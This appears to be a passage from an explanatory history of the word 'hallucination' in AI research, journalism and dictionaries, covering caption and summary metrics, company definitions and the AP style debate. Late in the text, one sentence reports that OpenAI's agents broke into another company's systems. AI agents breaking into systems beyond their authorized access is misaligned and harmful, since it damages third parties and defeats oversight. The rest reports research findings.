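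CHAIR finds absent objects in a caption by comparing it with a list of the objects in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues built these lists from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined objects of 80 kinds and written several captions for each picture. CHAIR converts the words of a caption to these 80 kinds, so "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It treats an object as present if someone outlined it or mentioned it in one of the human-written captions. With only one of these sources, the measured rates were too high because CHAIR treated real objects as absent. The outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both "tables", and caption writers leave out much of what they can see.

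CHAIR ignores wrong colours, wrong actions and any object outside the 80 kinds. A program can also lower its rate by mentioning fewer objects. Rohrbach and colleagues accepted that captions normally leave things out, but suggested that other measures should take account of important objects a caption misses. (Ji and colleagues later printed CHAIR<sub>i</sub> with a different denominator, the number of objects in the picture. If the woman and the phone were the only objects listed for the photograph, the caption with the bench would then score 1/2 instead of 1/3.)

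### Higher scores and more absent objects

The usual measures of caption quality compare a caption with ones people wrote for the same picture. One of them, CIDEr, gave the caption that wrongly mentioned a bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54. SPICE also gave the caption with the bench a higher score, while METEOR gave the correct one a slightly higher score. Wrong words lower a caption's score on all three measures, but a caption with enough right words can still score well.

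This matters because engineers also use such scores in training. Programs usually learn by predicting the next word of human captions. In another method, self-critical training, the program writes whole captions and learns to produce those with higher CIDEr scores. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five programs trained both ways. The table gives CIDEr scores multiplied by 100.

| Program | CIDEr, usual training | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions with an absent object, usual training | Captions with an absent object, self-critical |
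|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five programs. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that CIDEr penalizes absent objects too lightly, so a program can gain more from the other words in a caption than it loses for naming an object that isn't there.

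They also looked at a captioning program trained against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish machine captions from human ones. Its CIDEr score was 79.3, compared with 100.4 for the same program under the usual training, but the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image was also lower, at 8.2 per cent instead of 10.7. People seldom mention objects that are not there, so such a mention probably helps a discriminator identify a machine caption. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on brain scans, a discriminator had the opposite effect because the images it learned from were unbalanced.

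In another test, Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from naming any absent object. For a photograph of a bed without a cat, the unrestricted program wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" and scored 69.7 on CIDEr. The restricted program wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it" and scored 52.5. After the unrestricted program named an absent object, its remaining words differed from those of the restricted version 47.3 per cent of the time, and one absent object sometimes led to another.

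### Forks that go with broccoli

Captioning programs most often invented furniture, especially dining tables, typically after words such as "sitting". The invented objects usually suited the scene, like a surfboard on a beach. This suggested that the programs were relying on a prior, learned from captions, about which words commonly go together.

To check, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one network to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. Their example is the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", for a picture with no fork. The picture network predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The word network's top three guesses for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". They scored agreement with the word network as

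language consistency = 1 / (rank of the word among the network's guesses),

which is 1 for "fork" and would have been 1/3 for "bowl".

They then removed parts of TopDown one by one. The full program named an absent object in 10.8 per cent of its captions in this test. The rate rose to 14.2 per cent without the part that focused on particular regions of the picture, and to 25.7 per cent without the detailed map of the regions as well. Versions that named more absent objects tended to make errors that agreed with the word network, and the others tended to make errors that agreed with the picture network. Captions depended more on the prior when the program could use less of the picture, as with Baker and Kanade's faces at large enlargements.

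TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent when the test pictures contained pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training.

Finally, people rated five captions for each of 500 pictures. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings, and combining it with CHAIR raised the correlation to 0.32. The gain was small, perhaps because raters care about more than whether the objects exist. Users who cannot see the picture cannot easily notice an error such as the bench. In an earlier study that Rohrbach and colleagues cite, people with visual impairments differed in whether they preferred a caption to be complete or correct.

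CHAIR has remained in use on models newer than the programs it was designed for. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) applied it to larger models trained on both pictures and text, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applied it to models asked to describe a picture "in detail". Longer descriptions tend to raise CHAIR<sub>s</sub>. Suppose each object a program mentions has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 14 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95³), while a description with twenty has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 5 per cent in both cases. A high share of faulty descriptions may therefore reflect their length more than the model's reliability.

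### Fabricated facts in reports and headlines

Researchers working on text had found a similar conflict between accuracy and the usual scores. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) described networks trained to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, and used "hallucinate" for statements the tables did not support. One report said the Houston Rockets had out-rebounded themselves, 49 to 49. A separate program measured such errors by extracting claims from each report, such as a team's points, and looking them up in the table. On the test games, about 72 per cent of the claims extracted from the best network's reports matched the table. A simple program that inserted numbers into fixed sentences reached 99 per cent, but its BLEU score, which measures similarity to the journalists' reports, was 6.8 against the network's 14.5.

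Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, counted errors in headlines that a network had written from the first sentence of a news story. They checked 100 headlines by hand and judged 68 faithful, 27 "fake" and 5 too incomplete to classify. They called the errors "fake facts" rather than hallucinations, and believed they were the first to study faithfulness in this type of summarization, where a program writes its own sentences instead of copying whole ones. (Tait had complained of much the same failure in FRUMP 35 years earlier.)

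In one example, the story reported that the return of Bosnian Muslims had been delayed after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a scheme to take refugees home. The network's headline was "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia", which wrongly described the people as postponed instead of their return, and the agency as leaving the country instead of the scheme. The human headline was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed".

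The usual measure for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. In its simplest version,

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the human summary).

The two headlines share "bosnian", "moslems", "postponed" and "of", so the score is 8 / (9 + 5), or 0.57. Cao, Wei and colleagues considered this high for a headline they thought nearly useless.

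To reduce these errors, they used grammar software to extract short statements of who did what from the story, and gave these to the network along with the original sentence. The number of fake headlines fell from 27 to 6, and the average ROUGE score rose. Accuracy and overlap can therefore improve together, but no one could have detected the 27 errors from the overlap score alone.

### One article, three summaries

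Maynez and colleagues introduced categories for such errors. They define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the article does not support, and they classify hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. They judge separately whether the hallucinated content is true.

Suppose an article reads, "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday because of high winds. It will reopen on Wednesday." A journalist summarizes it as "High winds have closed the Eiffel Tower", and three programs each add two words to that summary.

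| Summary | Type of hallucination | True? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High winds have closed the Eiffel Tower since Wednesday. | Intrinsic | No | 0.88 |
| High winds have closed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. | Extrinsic | No | 0.88 |
| High winds have closed the Eiffel Tower in Paris. | Extrinsic | Yes | 0.88 |

The summary that mentions Paris is true but unfaithful, like the "2016" in the article about the London mayoral election. The scores are identical because each summary shares seven words with the journalist's summary. A faithful paraphrase, "Strong gusts shut the Eiffel Tower", shares only three and scores 0.46.

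### What annotators found in BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles. The first sentence of each article serves as its human summary, and the rest serves as the source. They chose 500 articles at random from the test set and paired each with its human summary and with summaries from four programs, for a total of 2,500 pairs.

Three trained annotators read each pair, marked any unsupported words and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore the quality of the writing. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had given the same label to at least one word. Some of the summaries counted as faithful may therefore have contained something that one or two annotators had marked. In a further round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful machine summaries were true.

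The four programs were PTGen, a network that could copy words from the article; TConvS2S, a network that also used the article's topics; TranS2S, a Transformer trained only on XSum; and BERTS2S, a Transformer that had first learned from a large body of other text.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
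| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

By this measure, the journalists' sentences contained hallucinations about as often as the programs' did. The first sentence of a news story often introduces people, places and dates that the rest of the story does not repeat, so the remaining text does not support them. Maynez and colleagues assumed, without checking, that these details were true.

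The programs had learned from more than 200,000 such sentences. Journalists add first names and years, so the programs learned to add them too, but they often lacked the right ones. XSum is not unusual in this. Ji and colleagues cite a study of a dataset that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article. In that dataset, 62 per cent of the sentences contained information missing from the box.

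The training data cannot be the whole explanation, since all four programs misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. BERTS2S did best overall, which Maynez and colleagues credited to its earlier training on other text. Its errors also tended to be shorter. PTGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, but the annotators marked 12,075 words in its output as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BERTS2S.

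### Are the additions usually false?

Maynez and colleagues concluded that more than 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But the annotators judged whether each summary as a whole was true, not each addition separately. A summary with a correct year and a wrong name counted as false, as did any summary the annotators disagreed on.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, separately judged all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 XSum summaries by a newer program, BART, and got a very different result. The source articles supported 1,921 of the items. Another 55 were intrinsic hallucinations. Of the 862 extrinsic ones, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. One summary expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and probably useful to readers.

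The two studies used different programs and units, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from better training. Cao, Dong and Cheung also left out invented events and other errors that do not involve a name or number. Their result does show that an unsupported detail is not necessarily false.

They also built a detector that compares two probabilities for each item in a summary: how likely a language model is to choose the item given only the rest of the summary, and how likely a model is to choose it given the article as well. If the article hardly raises the probability, the item is more likely to be wrong. The detector correctly judged whether an item was true for 91 per cent of the items, compared with 81 per cent for a rule that only checked whether the item appeared in the article. The rule did almost as well as the detector at judging whether the article supported an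 item, with both at about 93 per cent.

### Overlap and entailment

Maynez and colleagues tested the automatic scores against the annotators' judgments. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score ranked the summaries exactly as the annotators did, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (three versions) | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
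| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |

BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context instead of their spelling, but it still compares the summary with one written by a person. The human summaries were a poor standard of faithfulness here because more than three-quarters of them contained unsupported material.

An entailment test compares the summary with the article. Maynez and colleagues trained a network on pairs of sentences to predict whether one supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. In the Eiffel Tower example, an ideal test would reject all three summaries, including the true one about Paris, so it makes sense that entailment tracked faithfulness better than truth. Still, the correlation of 0.43 is only moderate. The network had learned from single sentences, not whole articles, and it classified 20 per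 cent of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles.

The question-answering test did worst. It generated questions from a summary and checked whether the article led to the same answers. One program had written that a coal mine collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. When the question was what type of mine had collapsed, the answer from both the summary and the article was "coal", so the answers matched despite the error.

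Maynez and colleagues also used entailment to choose the best of the four programs' summaries for each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5 per cent were faithful, compared with 26.9 per cent for BERTS2S alone, though ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100). They warned that a program could pass an entailment test just by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always supports.

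The version of OpenAI's GPT that added the correct "2016" to the mayoral summary had done badly on ROUGE and BERTScore, so Maynez and colleagues left it out of the human assessment. Their own evidence made those scores a weak reason to assume that its summaries were less faithful.

### One definition for many tasks

By 2022, researchers were counting hallucinations in several kinds of output and defining them differently. Ji and colleagues brought the work together in their survey, which covered summaries, dialogue, question answering, reports from data, translation and captions. They defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and let the source vary with the task. Their examples include these:

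| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel data: Pickwick Hotel, moderate price | The hotel has high prices | The hotel is in San Diego |
| Basketball table: Houston has 18 wins and 5 losses | Houston has 18 wins and 4 losses | Houston has won two games in a row |
| Chinese sentence: Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday | Jerry didn't go to the bookstore | Michael went happily, with a friend |
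| Photograph of a chest of drawers | There is a mirror on top | There are letters inside the drawers |

The definition was broader than the one most translation researchers used. They had reserved "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from the source, and might have called the sentence about Michael and his friend an ordinary mistranslation because it is mostly correct.

In their survey, Ji and colleagues took the categories of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but redefined them. Maynez and colleagues classified errors by where the unsupported material came from, while Ji and colleagues classified them by whether the output contradicted the source. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as intrinsic because it combines material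 from the article. Under the survey's definition it would be extrinsic because it contradicts nothing in the article. The survey's own example of an intrinsic error is a wrong approval year for the Ebola vaccine. Maynez and colleagues' definition would make this error extrinsic, because the year appears nowhere in the article. Liu and colleagues credit the survey with making the distinction standard, so the version that spread was the one based on contradiction.

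The survey's definition also covers some cases that few people would call hallucinations. When a model reveals a real person's email address from its training text, the harm comes from the address being correct, but Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the address is not in the source.

"Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" (2022) noted that users' tolerance for unsupported content varies by task. It described tolerance as very low for summaries and reports generated from data, and higher for casual conversation, where a reply that only repeated the source would be dull.

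Ji and colleagues justified the term by comparing such text with human hallucinations, which feel real. The comparison fits the bench and the vaccine date well, but it fits the "nonsensical" half of their definition poorly, because nonsense such as "Sughum gravecorn", the network's translation of "Look around you", does not seem real. The comparison is also not evidence of why earlier researchers chose the word. Rohrbach and colleagues put "hallucinating" in quotation marks in their abstract, and neither they nor Maynez and colleagues appealed to psychology to justify it.

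Question answering was the hardest task to fit into the scheme. A question usually comes without a document that contains the answer, and Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for the task. They noted that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which left little difference between an unfaithful answer and a false one.

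## How chatbot makers, newspapers and dictionaries took up the word

Companies that built chatbots had no source document to check answers against, a problem Ji and colleagues had found in question answering, so they mostly checked answers against facts about the world. Between 2021 and 2023, their public documents increasingly used "hallucination" to mean a false statement, and newspapers and dictionaries spread that meaning to the public.

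### Meta's BlenderBot and Galactica

In July 2021 Facebook (now Meta) released a chatbot that could search the internet. In the announcement, Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), the developers wrote that earlier chatbots "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently stated incorrect information. This definition does not refer to a source text.

The first BlenderBot, from 2020, relied on what it had learned in training. The new version writes a search query, reads the results, adds them to the conversation and then generates a reply. A reply that faithfully repeats an error from a web page will still be false.

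Facebook AI Research reported that its new chatbot, BlenderBot 2.0, reduced hallucinations from 9.1 to 3.0 per cent. The chatbot's ParlAI project page, intended for other researchers, lists the same two figures in a table of human judgments under the heading "Factually Incorrect".

| Chatbot | Factually consistent | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 75.5% | 9.1% |
| BlenderBot 2.0, searching the internet | 84.9% | 3.0% |
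| BlenderBot 2.0, choosing between the internet, its memory and neither | 79.1% | 6.0% |

The last two rows are for the same model in different settings. The announcement used the lower error rate. The rate was twice as high when the model had to decide whether to search.

"Factually incorrect" can also include outdated statements as well as invented ones. The first BlenderBot still placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots after he had won the 2021 Super Bowl with another team. The developers attributed this to outdated knowledge and described hallucination as a separate, worse fault. But people checking facts would presumably have marked both as incorrect, so the 9.1 per cent may include statements that had once been true.

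In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Meta put a public demonstration online on 15 November and took it down early on the 17th. According to Analytics India Magazine, every result came with a warning that outputs might be unreliable and that "Language Models are prone to hallucinate text."

The warning did not explain the word. Maynez and colleagues had used "to hallucinate text" for what a model must do to write a story, and in that sense Galactica hallucinated everything it produced. Users had to infer from the mention of unreliability that the word meant an error here. *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, Facebook's model card describing the model and its limits, was more explicit. It said that truthful output was not guaranteed, and that training on high-quality academic text did not prevent hallucination, especially about less popular and less cited concepts. This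 fits the later proof by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training text.

Users soon found such errors. Vice reported that some of Galactica's citations credited real authors with papers that did not exist. Academics writing in The Conversation had asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, such as mixing up related algorithms. The academics called the results "nonsense" and Galactica a "bullshit generator", but did not use "hallucination". The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) summarized the criticism as being about convincing "false information", which could be as small as a wrong date or reference. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, "hallucination" was still one of several names for the problem.

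Willison (2023) quotes one of Galactica's developers, who recalled a year later that the demonstration had carried "four disclaimers about hallucinations". The team of eight had assumed that people would accept an imperfect model in good faith, and the developer admitted that this had not worked. The same disclaimers appeared under correct and incorrect results, so users could not rely on them to tell the two apart.

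### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI published the most detailed company definition of "hallucination" in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. According to the report's "system card", which describes GPT-4's risks, the model tends to hallucinate, or "produce content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources".

This is very close to the definition in the survey by Ji and colleagues, "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". But OpenAI's version replaces "unfaithful" with "untruthful" and "the provided source content" with "certain sources", so it mixes factuality with faithfulness.

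A footnote distinguishes the two standards. In a closed-domain hallucination, the model is told to use only the information in a given text but makes up something extra. In an open-domain hallucination, the model "confidently" states something false about the world, and the error does not depend on a specific input such as a supplied text.

Suppose a user asks GPT-4 to summarize an article about the closure of the Eiffel Tower, using only information from the article. If the article doesn't name the city and the summary adds "in Paris", that is a closed-domain hallucination, even though it is true. If another user asks where the tower is without providing an article, "Paris" is correct, and "Lyon" would be an open-domain hallucination.

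OpenAI's closed-domain and open-domain types roughly match the older distinction between faithfulness and factuality. However, Maynez and colleagues applied both checks to the same summary, while OpenAI applied the first only when the model was given a text to work from and the second only when it was not. A summary that copies a false figure from an article therefore fits neither type. It is not a closed-domain hallucination because it adds nothing to the article, and it is not an open-domain one because it depends on an input.

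OpenAI tested for both types. For the open-domain test, it collected real examples of output flagged as false and prepared a set of correct information to compare answers with. For the closed-domain test, it used both humans and GPT-4 itself as judges. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

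The main part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a 19-point gain over GPT-3.5, but on "factuality evaluations", whose questions OpenAI had designed to be difficult. These are probably the same tests, though OpenAI does not say so. If they are, OpenAI presented one measurement under two names, as Meta had done with BlenderBot.

A gain in percentage points also doesn't show by what proportion errors fell, because that depends on the starting accuracy. A 19-point gain from 40 per cent accuracy cuts the share of wrong answers by about a third, from 60 to 41 per cent, while the same gain from 70 per cent cuts it by almost two-thirds, from 30 to 11 per cent. Because the questions were deliberately hard, neither 41 nor 11 per cent would be the error rate in ordinary use.

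OpenAI warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models, but it offered no measurement of this effect. In a hypothetical case, a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and a wary user checks 80 of the answers at random. On average, 2 errors get through. If a better model gives only 5 wrong answers but the user checks nothing, all 5 get through.

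The word "confidently" in the open-domain definition is hard to apply because OpenAI did not specify whether it meant the tone of an answer or the probability that the model assigns to it. After its first stage of training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80 per cent were right about 80 per cent of the time. Further training on human preferences made it less well calibrated. A chatbot can also write in an assured tone when it assigns its answer a low probability.

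One of OpenAI's examples is also hard to classify as a hallucination. A multiple-choice question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name was Elvis. GPT-4 chose "Presley", but the answer was "Perkins". The choice is factually wrong, so it could count as an open-domain hallucination, but GPT-4 did not make anything up. It picked the surname that most often follows "Elvis". OpenAI described the mistake as missing a subtle detail.

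In another footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that "hallucinations" could suggest anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to non-human things. It wrote that this could cause harm or give people "incorrect mental models of how the model learns", but it still used the word and did not suggest another.

### The claim that a reporter introduced the term

The press had not always used the word for false statements. Wired's March 2018 headline, for example, was about deliberate attacks on recognition programs. By July 2021, at least one technology site was using it in that sense. Engadget's *Facebook's BlenderBot chat AI* says the first BlenderBot has "a strong tendency to hallucinate knowledge" and compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Engadget very likely took the phrase "hallucinate knowledge" from Facebook's announcement,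 which also uses it.

The Next Web used the word more harshly when it covered Galactica's withdrawal. It wrote that language models "hallucinate, lie, omit", and that Meta had no idea how to fix "the hallucination problem". The article did not define the phrase, which suggests that the writer expected readers of a technology site to know or guess its meaning.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing early the next year. In August 2023 AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, reported that the use of "hallucinations" for chatbot responses "has been attributed" to Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Roose had used the term in a 16 February 2023 article about an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot.

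Roose cannot have introduced the word, because Facebook's announcement and the Engadget article had both used the verb for a chatbot's false statements 19 months earlier. His article may well have helped popularize it among people who did not read technology sites or research papers. The New York Times followed with an explainer on chatbot hallucinations on 1 May 2023.

While reporting on a dispute among doctors over whether to replace the word, AuntMinnie asked ChatGPT, "Do you hallucinate?" ChatGPT answered no, on the grounds that it had no sensory experiences, emotions or consciousness. The denial is reasonable in the clinical sense of the word, but it was false in the sense the article was about and would itself count as a hallucination.

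Digital media used "hallucinate" 85 per cent more in 2023 than the year before, according to Dictionary.com, which drew on data from thousands of publications (VKTR, *'Strike,' 'Rizz,' 'Wokeism,' 'Indicted' and 'Wildfire' make the dictionary's shortlist*, 2023).

That figure covers the verb in all its senses, including its use in articles about illness and drugs. Suppose a group of publications used it 100 times in 2022 and 185 times in 2023. If the number of uses about people stayed the same, all 85 additional uses were about AI, and AI accounted for at least 46 per cent of the 2023 total. AI's share could be lower if articles about human hallucinations also became more common. Comparing two years also cannot show when the rise began, or how much of it was due to ChatGPT, Bing or any one article.

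### Two dictionaries choose "hallucinate"

Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com both made "hallucinate" their word of the year for 2023, after adding a definition for AI that year. University of Cambridge (2023) gives the older definition as seeming to see, hear, feel or smell something that does not exist, usually because of illness or a drug. In the new definition, an artificial intelligence that hallucinates "produces false information".

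Cambridge's lexicographers look for new meanings in a collection of more than two billion words of written and spoken English. In Cambridge Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2023* (2023), they explain that one clue to the new meaning of "hallucinate" was a change in the verb's subject. The subject had typically been a person, as in "the patient hallucinated", but it could now be an AI. Computer scientists had written about hallucinating programs for decades, but apparently too rarely for a general dictionary to include that sense.

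The lexicographers also say they worded the definition to make clear that AIs do not have feelings or thought processes like those of humans. The phrase "produces false information" does avoid suggesting that an AI experiences anything. But the same definition explains artificial intelligence as a computer system with "some of the qualities that the human brain has", which partly undermines that aim.

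Cambridge chose the word because its new meaning "gets to the heart of why people are talking about AI". Wendalyn Nichols, the dictionary's publishing manager, said it showed that people still need to think critically when they use AI tools. Cambridge also had a commercial reason to stress that chatbots hallucinate. On the page announcing its choice, it compared chatbots with its dictionary and gave hallucination as one reason to prefer definitions that experts had written and checked.

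The University of Cambridge's examples show how far the meaning had moved from unsupported summaries. A US law firm had cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT in court, and a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Both are errors about the world, with no source document involved.

Henry Shevlin, then an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that people had previously thought of misinformation as a human product, such as rumour or propaganda. "Hallucinate", he said, implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality", and that agent is the AI, not the user. The survey by Ji and colleagues makes the opposite comparison, likening the reader of a convincing text to a hallucinating patient. Shevlin thought the verb's popularity showed people's readiness to describe AI in human terms, not a widespread belief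 that it was sentient.

Dictionary.com's definition, as CBS News (2023) reported it, also requires that the false information be "contrary to the intent of the user" and that the AI present it as true. The first requirement excludes invention the user asked for, such as a short story or one of Baker and Kanade's enlarged faces. Cambridge's short definition has no such exception, so a strict reader could apply it to any fiction a chatbot writes on request.

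Dictionary.com based its choice of "hallucinate" as 2023 word of the year on both lookup statistics and a judgment about the times. Smithsonian Magazine's *'Hallucinate' Is Dictionary.com's Word of the Year for 2023* (2023) reports that lookups of the word rose by 46 per cent, less than the average rise of 62 per cent for AI-related words. People also look up words that puzzle them, so these figures are evidence of attention to the word but don't establish that people accepted it. Grant Barrett, the site's head of lexicography, said the word captured the gap between "the perfect future we envision and the messy one we actually achieve". KTVZ (2023) quotes a blog post in which Barrett and a colleague called their choice a "confident projection" that AI would be among the most consequential developments of their lifetime.

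Smithsonian Magazine adds that computer scientists had used "hallucinate" since at least 1971, eleven years before Tait's thesis. The date alone does not show whether the early use referred to an error, a method or something else, so Tait's remains the oldest documented use for a program's mistake.

Two cases from earlier in this history show the practical effect of the new definitions. In one, a summary adds a true detail missing from the article, such as "in Paris". In the other, a summary copies a false figure from the article.

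| Definition | Adds a true detail | Copies a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| OpenAI, closed-domain, 2023 | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Facebook, 2021 | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Cambridge, 2023 | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Dictionary.com, 2023 | Not a hallucination | Depends on what the user wanted |

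The table omits OpenAI's open-domain definition because that definition does not apply to summaries. Facebook's and Cambridge's definitions give the opposite result to the survey's in both cases. A researcher who tests summaries and a reader who has looked up the word can therefore agree on every fact in a summary but disagree about whether it contains a hallucination.

Some journalists later classified errors along the same lines as the dictionaries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to how AI assistants get news wrong, puts "hallucinations" under fabricated facts. It has a separate type of accuracy error for "lack of fidelity to sources", which is what researchers on summarization had meant by hallucination. Out-of-date information is also a separate type, so the first BlenderBot's claim about Tom Brady would not be a hallucination under this classification.

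### The Associated Press and the request for a ban

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a stylebook that many newsrooms follow. In August 2023, AP issued rules for its own use of AI. Poynter (2023) described these rules as warning of the technology's tendency to "hallucinate". At about the same time, AP added advice to the stylebook on covering AI. *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir), AP's announcement of the additions, describes the problem as a tendency to generate "inaccurate responses". In it, AP also tells journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and language that attributes human characteristics to them.

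AP sometimes advises against individual words. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, May 2026) reported that AP's new edition told writers to avoid "vibe coding", slang for programming with the help of AI, except in quotations.

That August, someone on the social network Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" from news reports about AI fabrications, calling it "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term". The photography news site PetaPixel quoted the request in *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) and thought the criticism was fair. It reported that AP did not seem likely to change its position yet but might return to the question. This was PetaPixel's impression of AP's reply, so it is weak evidence of what AP intended.

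A wider argument about describing AI in human terms began a week later. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of a security incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading" because of such language, and that many others joined the debate.

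On 23 September, AP's stylebook team posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and told writers to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics. AP had given that advice three years earlier, but its 2023 announcement did not include the flat statement about what AI systems cannot do.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, a mocking article on the website Futurism, collected objections from employees of three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AIs clearly think and understand. He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Ball was referring to OpenAI's claim to have solved one of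 them, which Landymore describes as controversial.

The third objector was Shevlin, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. He noted that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving, and argued that people often use words about the mind "without literal commitment". In 2023 he had also distinguished people's choice of words from their beliefs about AI.

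Ball's argument is about thinking and understanding. Even if he is right, an ability to solve mathematical problems is not evidence that a system has perceptions, true or false. Rozenshtein's objection applies to AP's statement about AI but mostly not to its advice on "hallucinate", since a newsroom can avoid a word that confuses readers without taking a position on machine minds. OpenAI had similarly warned in its 2023 footnote that the word could mislead people about how a model learns. Shevlin's argument supports keeping "hallucinate", provided readers understand it as a figure of speech.

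None of the three was defending "hallucinate" in particular, and the word does not appear in the sentences of AP's post that Landymore quotes. There is also no evidence that the post was a reply to the request on Bluesky. AP had neither banned the verb by name nor approved it, but writers who follow the post's advice strictly would probably avoid it, because Cambridge's older definition is about human experience.

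According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), AP told journalists to instead describe a system's function and performance, and to identify its makers and the people it might affect. A reporter following this advice might replace "the chatbot hallucinated a source" with "the chatbot cited a paper that does not exist". The second version is slightly longer, but readers can tell what kind of error occurred without knowing which definition of hallucination the reporter had in mind.

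Journalists continued to disagree about such language. In November, Davis (2026) argued in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, that human terms can exaggerate the threats people see in AI. Five days after AP's post, Agence France-Presse, another large news agency, used the disputed word in the title of an opinion piece for World News Day, *Would you like your news with or without hallucinations?* by Phil Chetwynd (2026). Its Spanish edition kept the word in the headline as *alucinaciones*.

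## How courts and standards bodies use the word

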